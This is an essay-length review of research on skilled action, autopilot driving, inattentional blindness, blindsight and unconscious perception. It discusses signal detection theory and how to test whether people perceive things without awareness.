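Anders Ericsson argued that experts resist becoming automatic. People let the skill of tying shoelaces run by itself once their bows are good enough, but a professional has to keep control of her technique to improve it. Arsal and colleagues, including Ericsson, asked 52 golfers to think aloud while putting from about one and two metres. The more skilled half had an average handicap of 4 and the less skilled half an average of 23. They report that the more skilled golfers voiced more thoughts, and that both groups voiced more on the longer putts. The groups did not differ reliably in how often they mentioned the mechanics of the stroke.

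This is good evidence against the claim that experts do not attend to what they are doing, but weaker evidence about whether they attend to the movement itself. A putt takes about ten seconds from sizing it up to finishing the stroke, which leaves time to talk about the slope and distance. The stroke itself is too quick for anyone to say much about it while making it.

Toner and colleagues argue, with examples from several fields, that too little attention can also cause mistakes. In one experiment, skilled chess players had to find the quickest checkmate in a position that had a familiar solution in five moves and a less familiar one in three. After finding the familiar solution, they said they were looking for a better one, but their eye movements showed that they kept looking at the parts of the board that mattered for the solution they already had. They were trying hard and attending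 closely, but were wrong about where their attention was.

### Controlling a movement without attending to it

These results best fit the claim that experts attend to their goals and not to their movements. This explains why tones don't disturb an easy putt, why monitoring the foot slows a good dribbler, and why skilled golfers still have plenty to say while preparing to putt. When Toner and Moran asked 18 expert golfers, straight after ten putts, what they had been thinking, the most common answer was "just look at the target". Forgetting may explain some of the detail missing from experts' reports, but testing this would require comparing what the same experts report during a movement with what they report later.

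Wayne Christensen, John Sutton and Doris McIlwain propose that thought deals mostly with strategy, which changes with the situation, while automatic processes deal mostly with movement, which varies less. They call their account "mesh" because they think the two are closely connected. On this account, thought often directly affects how a person moves, whereas in the two-loop theory of typing the outer loop has no information about the keystrokes. Ivy (2023), in *Getting Sophisticated*, gives the example of elite cricketers, who do better than novices when they have as little as 80 milliseconds to anticipate the ball. They start the swing before they have finished judging where the ball will go, and adjust it as they swing, so it is hard to separate the judgement from the movement.

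Bermúdez accepts that attending to the parts of a practised movement is harmful, but he thinks that a skilled person must keep her goal in mind throughout. Otherwise she may act like someone who sets off for the sweet shop and absent-mindedly drives home. Her goal guides her attention even when she cannot describe where it goes. Cricket batters, for instance, are taught to keep their eyes on the ball and believe that they do, but eye-tracking shows that they look away early to where they expect it to bounce. The very best batters also turn their heads to follow the ball all the way, and look ahead a second time to where it will meet the bat.

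Cappuccio rejects any such compromise. He argues that the more someone controls a performance by reflection, the less skilful it is. He says that if an expert's strategic decisions help her, it is only because they are habits too, and that a good result is not enough to show that a performance was expert. Given these two replies, it is hard to see how a thoughtful skier's success could count against his view. He would have to say that Toner and Moran's golfers became less skilful when they adjusted their technique, although they holed just as many putts. He counts the form of a movement as part of the skill, so he could point to the altered timing of their strokes, but a golfer who is correcting a fault wants her stroke to change.

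An expert who lets her movements run automatically still needs a way to notice when they go wrong. Mylopoulos (2023), in *Skilled Action and Metacognitive Control*, argues that such an expert monitors her own control, largely through a feeling of ease or difficulty. In one experiment behind this idea, people pressed a left or right key to match an arrow. Just before that arrow appeared, the experimenters flashed another one too briefly for people to notice. When both arrows pointed the same way, people responded faster and felt more in control of the coloured disc that appeared after they pressed the key.

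Pressing keys is very different from playing golf, but a golfer could know from a similar feeling that her stroke has gone wrong before the ball misses. She would then know something about how well she is doing without knowing how she does it. The feeling can also mislead her, since in the experiment an arrow that people had not noticed changed it.

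## Does a driver on autopilot know what is happening on the road?

Drivers sometimes seem to lose track of a whole journey. The Australian philosopher David Armstrong described someone who has been driving for a very long time and suddenly "comes to", realising that he has covered a long distance without being aware of what he was doing. Futility Closet's *Autopilot* (2019) quotes the passage from Armstrong's book *The Nature of Mind*. Armstrong argued that the driver must have perceived the road, or the car would be in a ditch, but that "he does not perceive his perceiving", meaning that he was not aware of perceiving the road.

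If the driver knew that the road was bending left but did not know that he knew it, he is a counterexample to the strong version of the KK principle. A defender could adopt the weaker version instead and say that the driver was in a position to know that he knew, since a question from a passenger would have made him aware of it. But Armstrong may not have described the driver correctly, because the driver's only evidence about what he was aware of during those miles is that he now remembers nothing.

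### What the driver is supposed to show about consciousness

According to higher-order theories of consciousness, a mental state is conscious only if the person is aware of being in it. Armstrong compared this awareness to perception, as if by an inner sense directed at one's own mind. David Rosenthal and others take it to be a thought, roughly "I am seeing a bend". The driver seems to fit these theories well. His eyes and hands worked normally, yet many people feel that he did not consciously see the road. A higher-order theorist can say that his mind was too busy with other things to notice that he was seeing it. Opponents who think that seeing the road is enough to experience it must say that he had experiences he was unaware of.

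The case of Armstrong's driver supports higher-order theories only if what he lacked was awareness of his own mind. This is doubtful even if he did not consciously see the road. A woman driving on ice consciously sees the ice, though she is thinking about the ice and not about her seeing it. The obvious difference between her and Armstrong's driver is that she is attending to the road. Higher-order theorists usually reply that awareness of one's own seeing need not be conscious, so she may have it without noticing. But then nobody can tell by reflection whether Armstrong's driver had it too.

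The driver may also have been conscious of the road all along, in one of two ways. He may have been aware of every bend but kept no memory of it, as people remember a meal but not each mouthful. Or he may have experienced the road outside the focus of his attention, as someone absorbed in a book still hears the rain. The philosophers Wayne Wright and Jason Ford have favoured an explanation of the second kind.

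Interrupting the driver at a bend to ask about the road may not show which of these explanations is right. He should describe the bend in detail if he was aware of it and would later have forgotten it, and more vaguely if he experienced it only in the background. But the question would probably make him attend to the road, so he might answer well even if he had been aware of nothing a second earlier. Researchers have therefore mostly asked people about things they had already passed, but people who can't report something may have been aware of it and forgotten it.

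### Who goes on autopilot, and when

Osborn and Blackmore (2006) used a questionnaire to collect accounts of driving on autopilot and found that it happens mostly to experienced drivers on familiar routes. Its older name, "highway hypnosis", came from the idea that a monotonous road puts drivers into a kind of trance, but practice seems to matter at least as much as monotony. Osborn and Blackmore also note that people may say they were conscious of the music or a conversation, but not of driving.

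The philosopher Daniel Dennett would reject the choice between these explanations. He holds that there are no fixed facts about someone's stream of consciousness independent of how it is probed, so whether the driver was conscious of the road is settled only afterwards, by how someone asks. Osborn and Blackmore tested this on 17 people who played a car-racing video game while listening to an audiobook. Sixteen times, either a light on the screen or a buzzer in the headphones prompted each player to say what they had just been aware of. If the prompt shaped the answer, the light should have produced more answers about driving. Players gave such answers after 74 of 128 lights (58 per cent) and 70 of 127 buzzers (55 per cent), which is no reliable difference. This counts only slightly against Dennett, because a light and a buzzer are similar ways of asking, and a racing game is very different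 from a dull drive home.

Psychologists now usually explain these journeys by mind wandering, a shift of attention from the task to one's own thoughts. In *Comparing Methods of Detecting Mind Wandering While Driving*, Barragan, Roberts and colleagues had two groups of 20 students drive a simulator for two 15-minute stretches. One group pressed a button whenever they noticed that their mind had wandered, about eight times per stretch. The other group heard a tone roughly every 40 seconds and reported whether their mind had been wandering just then. They reported mind wandering at more than half of the tones, about 12 times in one stretch and 14 in the other. One long daydream could coincide with several tones, so the counts are not strictly comparable, but they fit other evidence that people often daydream without realising it. A driver can therefore be unaware of what he is thinking about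 as well as of the road, and Armstrong said that his driver was unaware of everything in his own mind.

In *Hierarchical Control and Driving*, Ward, Cooper and Strayer (2013) put 27 people in a simulator on a straight motorway at a fixed speed. On some drives they also heard a series of numbers and had to repeat either the latest one or, in a harder version, the one from two places earlier. In still air, people kept a steadier position in their lane as the number task got harder, but in strong, unpredictable gusts of wind their position became less steady. Ward and colleagues explain this with the two loops that Logan and Crump proposed for typing. On their account, an inner loop keeps the car in its lane in predictable conditions and does better without interference from attention, but gusts require the outer loop.

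This weakens Armstrong's argument from the ditch. To stay on a calm, straight road, the driver has to steer in response to the edges of his lane, but that doesn't show he perceived the farm, the road signs or the cyclist in the distance. So we need to know how much of the road he perceived before we ask whether he was aware of perceiving it.

### Twenty drives along the same road

Charlton and Starkey (2012), in *Does Familiarity breed inattention?*, tried to produce autopilot in a simulator and then measure what drivers miss while on it. They recruited 29 people to drive the same 24 km of simulated country road, in a real car facing three large screens, for 20 sessions over three months. Twenty-four finished. A control group of 30 came for only one session. Whenever drivers in both groups noticed anything interesting, unusual or hazardous, or any Volkswagen Beetle, they had to sound the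 horn and name it aloud.

The regular drivers rated the road as easier and easier until about the seventh session. By the fifth or sixth, some remarked that they were "zoning out" or "going on autopilot". When the researchers replaced the scenery but kept every curve the same, the difficulty ratings went back up to their starting level.

Meanwhile the drivers became very good at spotting Beetles. By the third session at least nine in ten spotted both Beetles on their route. In the fifth session they spotted them from an average of about 44 m away, but in the tenth the average was more than 140 m on the first drive and nearly 200 m on the second. The control group missed more Beetles.

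In three of the sessions, Charlton and Starkey changed things along the road without warning anyone. Fewer than 10 per cent of the regular drivers noticed a new shed, and nobody noticed that a large farm silo had gone. Only two people reported that a direction sign was now in German. The drivers noticed some of the changes to the road itself much more often.

| Percentage of regular drivers who reported the change | Session 3 | Session 12 | Session 19 |
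|---|---|---|---|
| Centre line missing for 160 m | 83 | 88 | 92 |
| Edge lines missing for 160 m | 48 | 69 | 83 |
| Three white dots across the lane | 21 | 23 | 29 |
| New warning sign (a different one each time) | 41 | 35 | 21 |
| Oncoming police car | 62 | 69 | 63 |

The regular drivers also noticed the missing centre line from further away, about 7 m before the gap in session 3 and 20 m before it in session 19. However, only one person noticed when the broken centre line became a solid one. In the control group, 63 per cent reported the warning sign, compared with 21 per cent of the regular drivers in session 19. The control group reported the police car less often than the regular drivers did, at 34 per cent, but that difference was not quite statistically reliable.

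Charlton and Starkey explain the pattern with a model from their earlier *Driving without awareness* (2011), another simulator study that lasted 12 weeks. In this model, the driver consciously controls the car through an intentional "operating process", while an unconscious "monitoring process" constantly compares the road with stored examples of earlier driving. As long as the road matches those examples, monitoring is enough to keep the car going. With practice the examples cover more situations, so the driver needs the operating process less. The idea is close to Logan's account of skill as a growing stock of memories. The model would explain why drivers noticed a missing centre line, which they steer by, but not a missing silo, which makes no difference to driving.

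The failures resemble inattentional blindness, in which people miss something in plain view because they are attending to something else. In the best-known demonstration, people counting passes between basketball players often fail to see someone in a gorilla suit walk through the game. Forgetting is an unlikely explanation for the drivers' failures, because they could sound the horn as soon as they noticed something. A high response criterion is more plausible, since a driver on her nineteenth drive may see a pedestrian warning sign and not think it interesting enough to mention. That would not explain why nobody mentioned the silo, but a driver can miss its disappearance because she never learned that it was there.

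The drivers' success at detecting missing lines and Beetles is harder to interpret than Charlton and Starkey suggest. They take it as evidence that monitoring works well without awareness, but a driver who sounds the horn and says "no centre line" is aware of the change by then. An unconscious process may have detected the change and drawn her attention to it, or she may have been watching for it because she had seen the centre line vanish in two earlier sessions. The remarks about autopilot show that people sometimes drove without thinking, but not that they were doing so when they reached the missing line. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what practised drivers stop noticing than of whether they perceive things without being aware of them.

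### Walking round a signboard

To find perception without awareness, researchers need something that people demonstrably respond to but then cannot report. Hyman, Sarb and Wise-Swanson (2014), in *Failure to see money on a tree*, put a signboard on a university path and questioned people about 15 feet past it. Nobody walked into the sign. Of the 46 walkers without a phone or music player who answered, 41 knew they had passed it, compared with only 17 of the 27 who had been talking on a phone. People who moved aside within the last 5 feet were less likely to know about the sign than those who moved earlier (59 per cent against 82 per cent).

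In *Walking Without Awareness*, Harms, van Dijken and colleagues (2019) repeated the experiment with 234 people on a busy pavement in Utrecht. Again, everyone avoided the sign. A third recalled the sign and its text. Another 13 per cent first denied that there had been a sign, but remembered it when they turned round and saw its blank back or heard its text. The remaining 54 per cent did not remember it, and many were astonished. One man had moved so late that he had to swing his hip aside and lift his arm over the board, yet he did not seem to recognise it.

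Hyman and colleagues admit that their walkers may have noticed the sign and quickly forgotten it. Harms and colleagues think their recognition test makes this unlikely, because people can often recognise something they cannot recall. The test did bring out some faint memories. But the questions about the sign came at the end of an interview lasting about two minutes, after others about the route, people's thoughts and what they had been doing. Someone who had been aware of "something in the way" for half a second could easily have forgotten it by then, or might not have connected it with the back of a board they had approached from the front.

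In a second study, Hyman and colleagues watched what people did so that they didn't have to rely on memory. They clipped three dollar bills to a branch that hung over a narrow path at head height, so that everyone had to duck or lean to get past. All but 12 of the 396 passers-by avoided the branch, but only 70 stopped to look at the money or take it. Six per cent of people using a phone stopped, compared with 20 per cent of the others.

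People only needed to see the branch to move their heads out of the way, and the money on it played no part in guiding them. Nobody asked whether they had noticed the branch, so they may have been aware of what they were avoiding. Some may have seen the money and left it alone because they suspected a trick. The study shows that people can miss something valuable in front of their faces, but it is better evidence of inattentional blindness than of acting on information without awareness.

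Harms and colleagues compare their walkers to people with blindsight, and suggest that a separate visual pathway may have guided the walkers round the sign. Hyman and colleagues favour a similar division between vision for action and vision for recognising objects, though they acknowledge that it is controversial. Their results can be explained without such a division, because someone may register an obstacle well enough to step round it, and even experience it dimly, without attending enough to recognise it as a sign.

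### Looking at a motorcycle and forgetting it

In many collisions at junctions, a driver pulls out in front of a motorcycle and insists afterwards that she looked. The usual explanation is that she looked but failed to see it. In *The ‘Saw but Forgot’ error*, Robbins, Allen and colleagues (2019) used three simulator studies to test whether drivers might instead see the motorcycle and quickly forget it.

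In the third of these, 45 drivers wearing eye-tracking glasses came to a simulated crossroads with one vehicle approaching from each side. The researchers had first found the distance at which each driver would pull out about half the time, and they placed the vehicles there. When a driver started to pull out, the simulation stopped and they had to say what was coming. Sixteen drivers left out a motorcycle, and only three left out a car.

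Five of the sixteen had never looked directly at the motorcycle. The other eleven had looked at it for about as long as they looked at motorcycles they did report. But before pulling out, they made an average of 1.55 large head movements after their last look at a motorcycle they failed to report, compared with 0.64 after one they reported. More time also passed after that last look, 2.2 seconds compared with 1.0. Robbins and colleagues suggest that what people saw after turning their heads displaced the motorcycle from short-term memory. They propose that drivers should say "bike" to themselves when they see one, because they may remember the word even if they lose the visual memory.

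People can look at something without seeing it, as the gorilla experiment shows, and eleven is a small number of drivers. A driver who looked at the motorcycle without taking it in might also keep searching for a second vehicle, and so make extra head movements without having forgotten anything. Robbins and colleagues reply that the drivers' behaviour does not look like such a search, because they typically looked at the motorcycle, then at the car on the other side, then at the road ahead. Forgetting is the better explanation of these cases, but it is not certain.

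The walkers acted as if they knew about the signboard, but the drivers pulled out as if no motorcycle was coming. If the drivers forgot the motorcycle, they knew about it only for a moment, so this was not a case of knowing something without knowing that one knows it.

### Losing track of one's own driving

Talking on a phone seems to reduce how much of the road drivers take in. In *Cell Phone-Induced Failures of Visual Attention During Simulated Driving*, Strayer, Drews and Johnston found that drivers who talked on a hands-free phone were later worse at recognising billboards they had passed. Eye-tracking showed that they paid less attention even to things they looked at directly. Their implicit memory, which shows only in performance, was also worse. If the conversation had left perception intact and only stopped drivers from being aware of what they perceived, their implicit memory should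 have been normal.

Phone conversations also affect what drivers know about their own driving. In another simulator experiment, a hundred students drove through a town for about 20 minutes, half of them while talking on a hands-free phone. An experimenter counted serious errors, such as running a red light, and the students then rated how safely they had driven. Among students without a phone, those who made more errors tended to rate their driving as less safe (a correlation of −0.37). Among students on the phone, those who made more errors tended, if anything, to rate their driving as safer (a correlation of +0.25).

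On average, the phone users correctly rated their driving as less safe than the other drivers rated theirs. But they probably based this on the general belief that phones are dangerous rather than on noticing their own mistakes. A driver's belief about how well she is driving can therefore be true even if it depends very little on how she is actually driving. The drivers may also have noticed some mistakes and then forgotten them, since they gave their ratings at the end. The correlations compare different drivers, so they do not show how well any one driver would have noticed an error as it happened.

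### Perceived, forgotten or never taken in

Each of these explanations fits some of the findings. Drivers who missed the silo had probably never taken it in, so they had no hidden knowledge that it was gone. Most of the drivers who did not report a motorcycle had probably seen it and forgotten it. The walkers in Utrecht are the best evidence for perceiving something without being aware of it, because they failed to report an obstacle that had just changed where they walked. But they may have been briefly or dimly aware of it, and an interview a minute later cannot rule that out.

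All three may be true of Armstrong's driver. He probably steered by the lane markings with little or no awareness of them, missed most of the scenery, and was briefly aware of a few things he has since forgotten, such as a lorry braking ahead. Because he remembers none of it, the whole journey seems equally unconscious. None of the experiments supports higher-order theories over their rivals, since the people who were less aware of their surroundings in each experiment may just have been attending to them less.

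It is also unclear whether what guided the walkers counts as knowledge. A woman who steps round a board has information about where it is, but if she knows that something is in the way, she should be able to use this for more than placing her feet, such as steering a friend away from it. Suppose a driver brakes for a pothole on the way home and takes another lane the next morning, but denies ever having noticed a pothole. He would be a much better example of someone who knows what is on the road without knowing that he knows.

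## Can people see something without knowing that they see it?

The walkers in Utrecht who stepped round the signboard may have forgotten it before anyone asked them about it. Vision researchers can avoid this problem by asking about each stimulus right after showing it. In some experiments, people say they saw nothing but answer questions about the stimulus correctly far more often than they would by chance. Many researchers conclude that these people see the stimulus without being aware of it. Sceptics reply that these people see it faintly but are too cautious to say so.

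### Pointing at a light in a blind field

The primary visual cortex, at the back of the brain, receives most of the signals from the eyes. In the 1960s the psychologist Larry Weiskrantz removed it from a monkey named Helen, who then seemed completely blind. His student Nicholas Humphrey recalls in *Phenomenal consciousness* (2025) that he sat with her and rewarded any attempt to use her eyes. Within a week she was reaching for a small flashing light. Seven years later she could run round an arena full of obstacles picking up peanuts, though nobody could ask her what she saw.

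Weiskrantz tested DB, a man with damage to the right primary visual cortex who reported seeing nothing on his left. *Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account* describes the first tests, in which Weiskrantz and his colleagues flashed a light in the blind half of DB's visual field and asked him to guess where it was. He did only slightly better than chance when he answered by moving his eyes, but when he pointed with a finger, his answers closely matched the light's position. He could also tell an X from an O and a horizontal line from a vertical one, especially if they were large. DB insisted that he had been guessing and was astonished to learn how well he had done. Weiskrantz called this ability blindsight.

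Researchers have studied a man known as GY even more closely. Ian Phillips describes the case in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision* (2021), although he rejects the usual interpretation of it. A traffic accident when GY was eight destroyed almost all of his left primary visual cortex. GY says he lost all the vision to his right, and that as a boy he used to walk into lamp-posts. When researchers showed him bright spots on that side, he said he could see them only close to the centre of his gaze. Yet when he had to choose between two answers, he could distinguish facial expressions and directions of movement, and in some conditions he got the direction right almost every time.

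Forgetting cannot easily explain such results. *A little history goes a long way* (2020) describes how Weiskrantz gave patients "commentary keys", which they pressed immediately after each choice to report whether they had been aware of anything.

### Posting a card through a slot

In 1988, a patient known as DF had carbon monoxide poisoning that damaged the parts of her brain used to recognise shapes, but left much of her sight intact, including her colour vision. David Milner, Melvyn Goodale and their colleagues sat her in front of a slot that they could turn to different angles. When she had to hold a card at the same angle as the slot without reaching towards the slot, she was often badly wrong. But when she posted the card through the slot, she turned it as her hand moved, almost as accurately as people without brain damage.

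Milner and Goodale explain this with two visual pathways, one for recognising objects and one for guiding movements. They think only the first gives people conscious experience of what they see. Thomas Schenk objected in 2012 that DF may have relied on touch. He used a mirror to separate what she saw from what she felt, and found that her grip no longer matched an object's size when her fingers closed on nothing. Robert Whitwell and colleagues then let her feel an object of the same width every time. Her grip still varied with the width of the object she saw, which she could not have learned by touch.

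Caution does not explain DF's results, because she did answer, by holding the card at the wrong angle. Even if the two pathways work as Milner and Goodale describe, that does not settle what she experienced, since she may have seen the slot's angle in some way that helped her hand but not her judgement. *Rehabilitation of homonymous hemianopia* reports that some patients with blindsight can also turn a hand to fit the angle of a line they deny seeing. It is doubtful that DF *knew* the slot's angle, because she could use it for little besides posting a card.

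### Numbers hidden between letters

Researchers often look for unconscious perception in people with healthy brains by using masking, in which a pattern shown just before or after a stimulus makes it hard to see. In experiments that Anthony Marcel published in 1983, people recognised a word faster if a masked word with a related meaning came before it, even though they could not reliably say whether a masked word had appeared. Psychologists call this effect of one stimulus on the response to another "priming". Critics replied that Marcel had not tested people thoroughly enough to show that they couldn't detect the masked words.

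In a 1998 experiment by Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues, people pressed one key if a number was larger than 5 and another if it was smaller. Just before each number, a different one appeared for 43 milliseconds, with strings of random letters shown before and after to hide it. People responded faster when both numbers called for the same key. Brain recordings showed that the hidden number also began to activate the brain area controlling the hand that would press its key. When asked directly about the hidden numbers, people did little better than chance.

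### How a cautious observer can deny what she detects

Suppose a woman is watching a screen for a faint flash. The activity in her visual system varies from moment to moment even when nothing appears, a variation psychologists call noise. A flash adds a little activity, but not always enough to stand out from the noise. She says "seen" only when the activity exceeds a certain level, called her response criterion.

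Signal detection theory separates this criterion from her sensitivity, which is how well the activity distinguishes a flash from a blank screen. If the activity follows a bell curve with the same spread in both cases, her sensitivity is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

The hit rate is how often she says "seen" when there is a flash, and the false-alarm rate is how often she says it when there isn't. The function z turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1.

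If a flash raises the average activity by one standard deviation, d′ = 1. If she is cautious and sets her criterion two standard deviations above the average for noise, she will say "seen" to a flash only when it produces at least one standard deviation more activity than the average flash, which is true of about 16 per cent of flashes. Moving the criterion changes how often she says "seen", but not her sensitivity.

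| Criterion, in standard deviations above the noise average | Says "seen" when there is a flash | Says "seen" when there is none | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 69% | 31% | 1 |
| 1 | 50% | 16% | 1 |
| 2 | 16% | 2% | 1 |

Suppose that the flash comes in one of two intervals and she has to say which. She no longer needs a criterion, because she can pick the interval with more activity. Activity in the flash interval exceeds activity in the other by 1 on average, with a standard deviation of √2, so the flash interval has more activity, and she is right, about 76 per cent of the time. Even on trials where the activity stays below her criterion in both intervals, so that she would deny seeing any flash, she is right about 73 per cent of the time.

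An experimenter who looked only at those trials might conclude that she saw the flashes unconsciously, but a single faint signal explains both her denials and her success. Denial and success together are therefore not enough to establish unconscious perception. The calculation also does not show that she saw the flashes consciously, because it covers only activity and answers, not experience.

GY's criterion was even higher than the cautious woman's, which is 1.5 standard deviations above the neutral point halfway between the averages for noise and for a stimulus. Paul Azzopardi and Alan Cowey, whom Phillips cites, measured GY's at about two standard deviations above that point when he had to say yes or no. When they instead told him to say "yes" if he saw something and otherwise to guess, his bias towards "no" disappeared.

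### Is blindsight faint conscious vision?

Phillips argues that patients with blindsight do consciously see things in their blind fields, but so poorly and so differently from normal that they hesitate to call it seeing. One patient, DB, described having "feelings" when something appeared there. When Stoerig and Barth asked another patient, GY, whether he was *aware* of a spot instead of whether he *saw* it, he reported spots almost everywhere in his supposedly blind field.

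In *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, a reply to Phillips, Matthias Michel and Hakwan Lau accept that such patients are sometimes vaguely aware of something. They doubt that this explains the patients' success, because someone aware only that *something* appeared has no idea whether it was an X or an O. GY might also have learned to recognise the side effects of a stimulus, such as his own eye movements, and so know that something was there without seeing it.

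The two sides interpret the same patient differently. *Blind-Sight vs. Degraded-Sight* (2016) describes a woman, SL, who had to judge which way a pattern was moving. She said she was guessing on 90 per cent of the trials, and she got 55 per cent of those guesses right, slightly but reliably better than chance. Phillips cites this study because SL reported more awareness when she could choose between several degrees of it. Michel and Lau point out that with those options she reported awareness more than half the time, although she did no better than chance in four of the five tasks. Offering more degrees also does not remove the problem of caution, since she still had to decide how much evidence each one required.

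Michel and Lau's best evidence comes from an experiment that used weaker stimuli on GY's good side so that he was equally accurate on both sides. He reported awareness of 43 per cent of the stimuli on his good side and only 3 per cent on his blind side. Phillips replies that equal accuracy does not imply equal experience. A colour-blind driver can tell that a traffic light means "stop" from the position of the lamp, as reliably as other drivers can from its colour. Similarly, GY may have been using a strange kind of experience on his blind side and set a stricter criterion for reporting it.

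GY also bet money on his answers, and he bet high as often on his blind side as on his good side, so he was probably not more timid about one side in general. But his high bets matched his correct answers less closely on the blind side. He knew that he usually did well there, but was worse at telling which answers were right. Michel and Lau add that years of practice had not enabled him to do this, though one might expect practice to help if his experiences were merely unfamiliar.

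The bets are good evidence of GY's confidence, but it is less clear what they show about his experience. *Deflating inflation* objects that researchers in this tradition assume, without argument, that confidence and response criteria are good measures of what patients visually experience. A person can consciously see something strange and still have trouble judging what it is.

In another experiment, a pattern appeared either high or low, and GY had to name the place where it was *not*. This seems easy for anyone who consciously sees the pattern. When the pattern on his blind side was strong, he wrongly named its actual place 62 per cent of the time, almost as often as he named it when that was his task (64 per cent). The researchers concluded that he had processed the pattern unconsciously. Phillips suggests that GY named the place with the stronger signal, as he had when asked where the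 pattern was, and switched to the other place only if he was sure he had seen the pattern. His criterion for having seen it was so strict that he would hardly ever have switched. This explanation fits the numbers, though it would be odd for GY to keep naming the more likely place when he had been asked for the other one.

### A criterion that will not stay still

Azzopardi and Cowey found that GY's yes-or-no answers and his choices between two intervals indicated the same underlying sensitivity to moving patterns, but that his choices indicated more sensitivity to stationary ones. A fixed, cautious criterion cannot explain this difference. *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys* (2015) reports a similar gap in monkeys with damage to the primary visual cortex, although the monkeys leaned towards "yes" rather than "no".

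Azzopardi and Cowey later suggested that GY's criterion for stationary patterns might shift from trial to trial. If the cautious woman's criterion varied by one standard deviation, the variance in her yes-or-no answers would double, and her d′ of 1 would appear to be about 0.71 (1/√2). Her choices between intervals would not change, because they do not depend on a criterion. Phillips accepts this explanation and suggests that GY has too little past experience of such patterns to keep his criterion steady.

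Michel and Lau ask why this should happen with stationary patterns but not moving ones. They answer that GY sometimes consciously sees movement and can use that experience to keep his criterion steady, but has no such experience of stationary patterns. Phillips could say that GY has had more practice with movement in everyday life, but Michel and Lau note that there is no evidence for this.

Michel and Lau also question whether a criterion always reflects how willing someone is to say yes. Nerve cells that respond to elephants sometimes fire when there is no elephant, but people do not constantly see faint elephants. People may therefore have a *perceptual* criterion, a level of neural activity below which they see nothing, as well as the response criterion they use for their answers. If brain damage prevents activity in GY's brain from reaching his perceptual criterion, he may say no because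 he sees nothing. In mice, researchers have shifted the measured criterion by altering activity in the primary visual cortex at unpredictable moments. Michel and Lau think these shifts happened too quickly to reflect a change in the mice's response policy.

This shows that a criterion can be cautious in the statistical sense without the person being cautious in the ordinary sense, so GY's strict criterion alone does not imply hidden experience. But as Michel and Lau acknowledge, estimates of d′ and the criterion cannot distinguish a perceptual criterion from a response criterion. They ask what evidence could satisfy a sceptic who counts every shift in criterion as a change in how people respond. Such a sceptic could never accept that awareness differed between two conditions with the same sensitivity. Their complaint is fair, and similar to the one Dienes and Perner make about theorists who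 refuse to call any unconscious state mental.

Evidence about movement mostly favours Phillips. According to *Area V5*, GY was aware of fast, high-contrast movement and could judge its direction, but was neither aware of slow movement nor able to judge its direction. *Neural patterns of conscious visual awareness in the Riddoch syndrome* (2023) reports a similarly close link between awareness and accuracy in another patient, ST. Michel and Lau base their argument on faint, stationary or slow-moving patterns, and the dispute over those is unresolved.

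### Betting on what one saw

People may set their own standards for saying they have "seen" something, so researchers can instead ask them to compare their confidence in two answers. In *Human observers have optimal introspective access to perceptual processes*, Peters and Lau (2015) tested nine people with normal vision over 2,600 trials each. Each trial had two intervals, and only one contained a patch of stripes, tilted left or right, that flashed up between masks. In the main experiment, participants did not know that one interval had no patch. They judged the tilt in both intervals and bet on the answer in which they had more confidence.

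Someone who perceived the stripes unconsciously would get the tilt right more than half the time, but would bet on the real patch no more often than on the empty interval. Nobody showed this pattern. As soon as people could judge the tilt better than chance, they could also bet better than chance.

When participants judged 75 per cent of the tilts correctly, they bet on the real patch only 69 per cent of the time. Peters and Lau's model of an ideal observer, who uses all the information available to her, showed a similar gap. She judges the tilt from one noisy interval but has to compare two to place the bet, so her bets are less accurate than her tilt judgements even though she has full access to both intervals. The gap in participants' results therefore need not mean that they perceived anything unconsciously.

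Peters and Lau also surveyed opinion informally. Of those who replied, 94 per cent believed in subliminal perception, but 64 per cent thought researchers had not convincingly shown people identifying things they were unaware of. Lau defends blindsight in patients such as GY, so he takes this result to apply only to healthy observers.

However, a person could pass the betting test without seeing the tilt, by glimpsing something vague in one interval and nothing in the other, and betting on the first. Amerio, Michel and colleagues (2024), in *Unconscious Perception of Vernier Offsets*, avoided this problem by putting a stimulus in both intervals. Each stimulus was two short vertical lines, one above the other. The lines were exactly aligned in one interval, and in the other the top line was slightly to the left or right. People gave a direction each time and then said in which interval the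 offset had been more visible.

When the lines appeared for just under a thousandth of a second, with no mask, people got the direction right 55 per cent of the time, a little above chance. But they picked the interval with the offset only 47 per cent of the time, and 48 per cent with slightly longer flashes of 1.15 milliseconds. Peters and Lau had looked for this pattern and not found it.

The results failed two stricter tests of unconscious perception, so Amerio and colleagues did not claim to have proved it. With the 1.15-millisecond flashes, people got the direction right 62 per cent of the time when they picked the correct interval and 53 per cent when they picked the wrong one. They were also more likely to pick the correct interval when they got the direction right. If they had been completely unaware of the offset, getting one answer right should not have made them more likely to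 get the other right.

The two-interval method was also slightly biased. At the shortest duration, people picked the first interval about 61 per cent of the time. That preference does not explain why they did so badly, since they picked the first interval slightly less often when the offset was in it. A bigger problem is that people who get only 55 per cent of directions right have very little information, so even perfect access to it would hardly improve their choice of interval. The computer models that fitted the results best were ones in which people had slightly imperfect access to what they had perceived.

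Other versions of the experiment have had mixed results. Amerio and colleagues describe one that used emotional faces and found no unconscious perception. In another, still a preprint when they wrote, people could tell whether a stream of images showed mostly living or non-living things but couldn't say where this was more visible.

### Comparing answers with reaction times

Peters and Lau acknowledge that betting tests do not rule out priming, because priming affects how fast people respond, not what they say. The usual argument for unconscious priming compares a direct test, in which people cannot say what the hidden number was, with an indirect test, in which the number changes their reaction times. Researchers conclude that the number affected people without their awareness.

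Sascha Meyen and colleagues showed in 2022 that this comparison can be misleading, because the direct test measures how often people are right on individual trials, while the indirect test measures whether an average difference is reliable. With enough trials, even a tiny difference is reliable.

Suppose a hidden number changes reaction times by 20 milliseconds on average, while reaction times vary from trial to trial with a standard deviation of 100 milliseconds. Then d′ is 20/100, or 0.2, and anyone who used each reaction time to guess which kind of number had come before would be right only 54 per cent of the time. Suppose people asked directly are also right 54 per cent of the time. In a direct test of 100 trials, someone who was only guessing would do at least that well about one time in four, so the researchers would report that people were at chance. But over 1,000 reaction-time trials,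 500 of each kind, luck would produce a 20-millisecond difference in fewer than one experiment in 500. The researchers would therefore report strong priming by a number nobody could identify, although the responses in both tests contained the same amount of information per trial.

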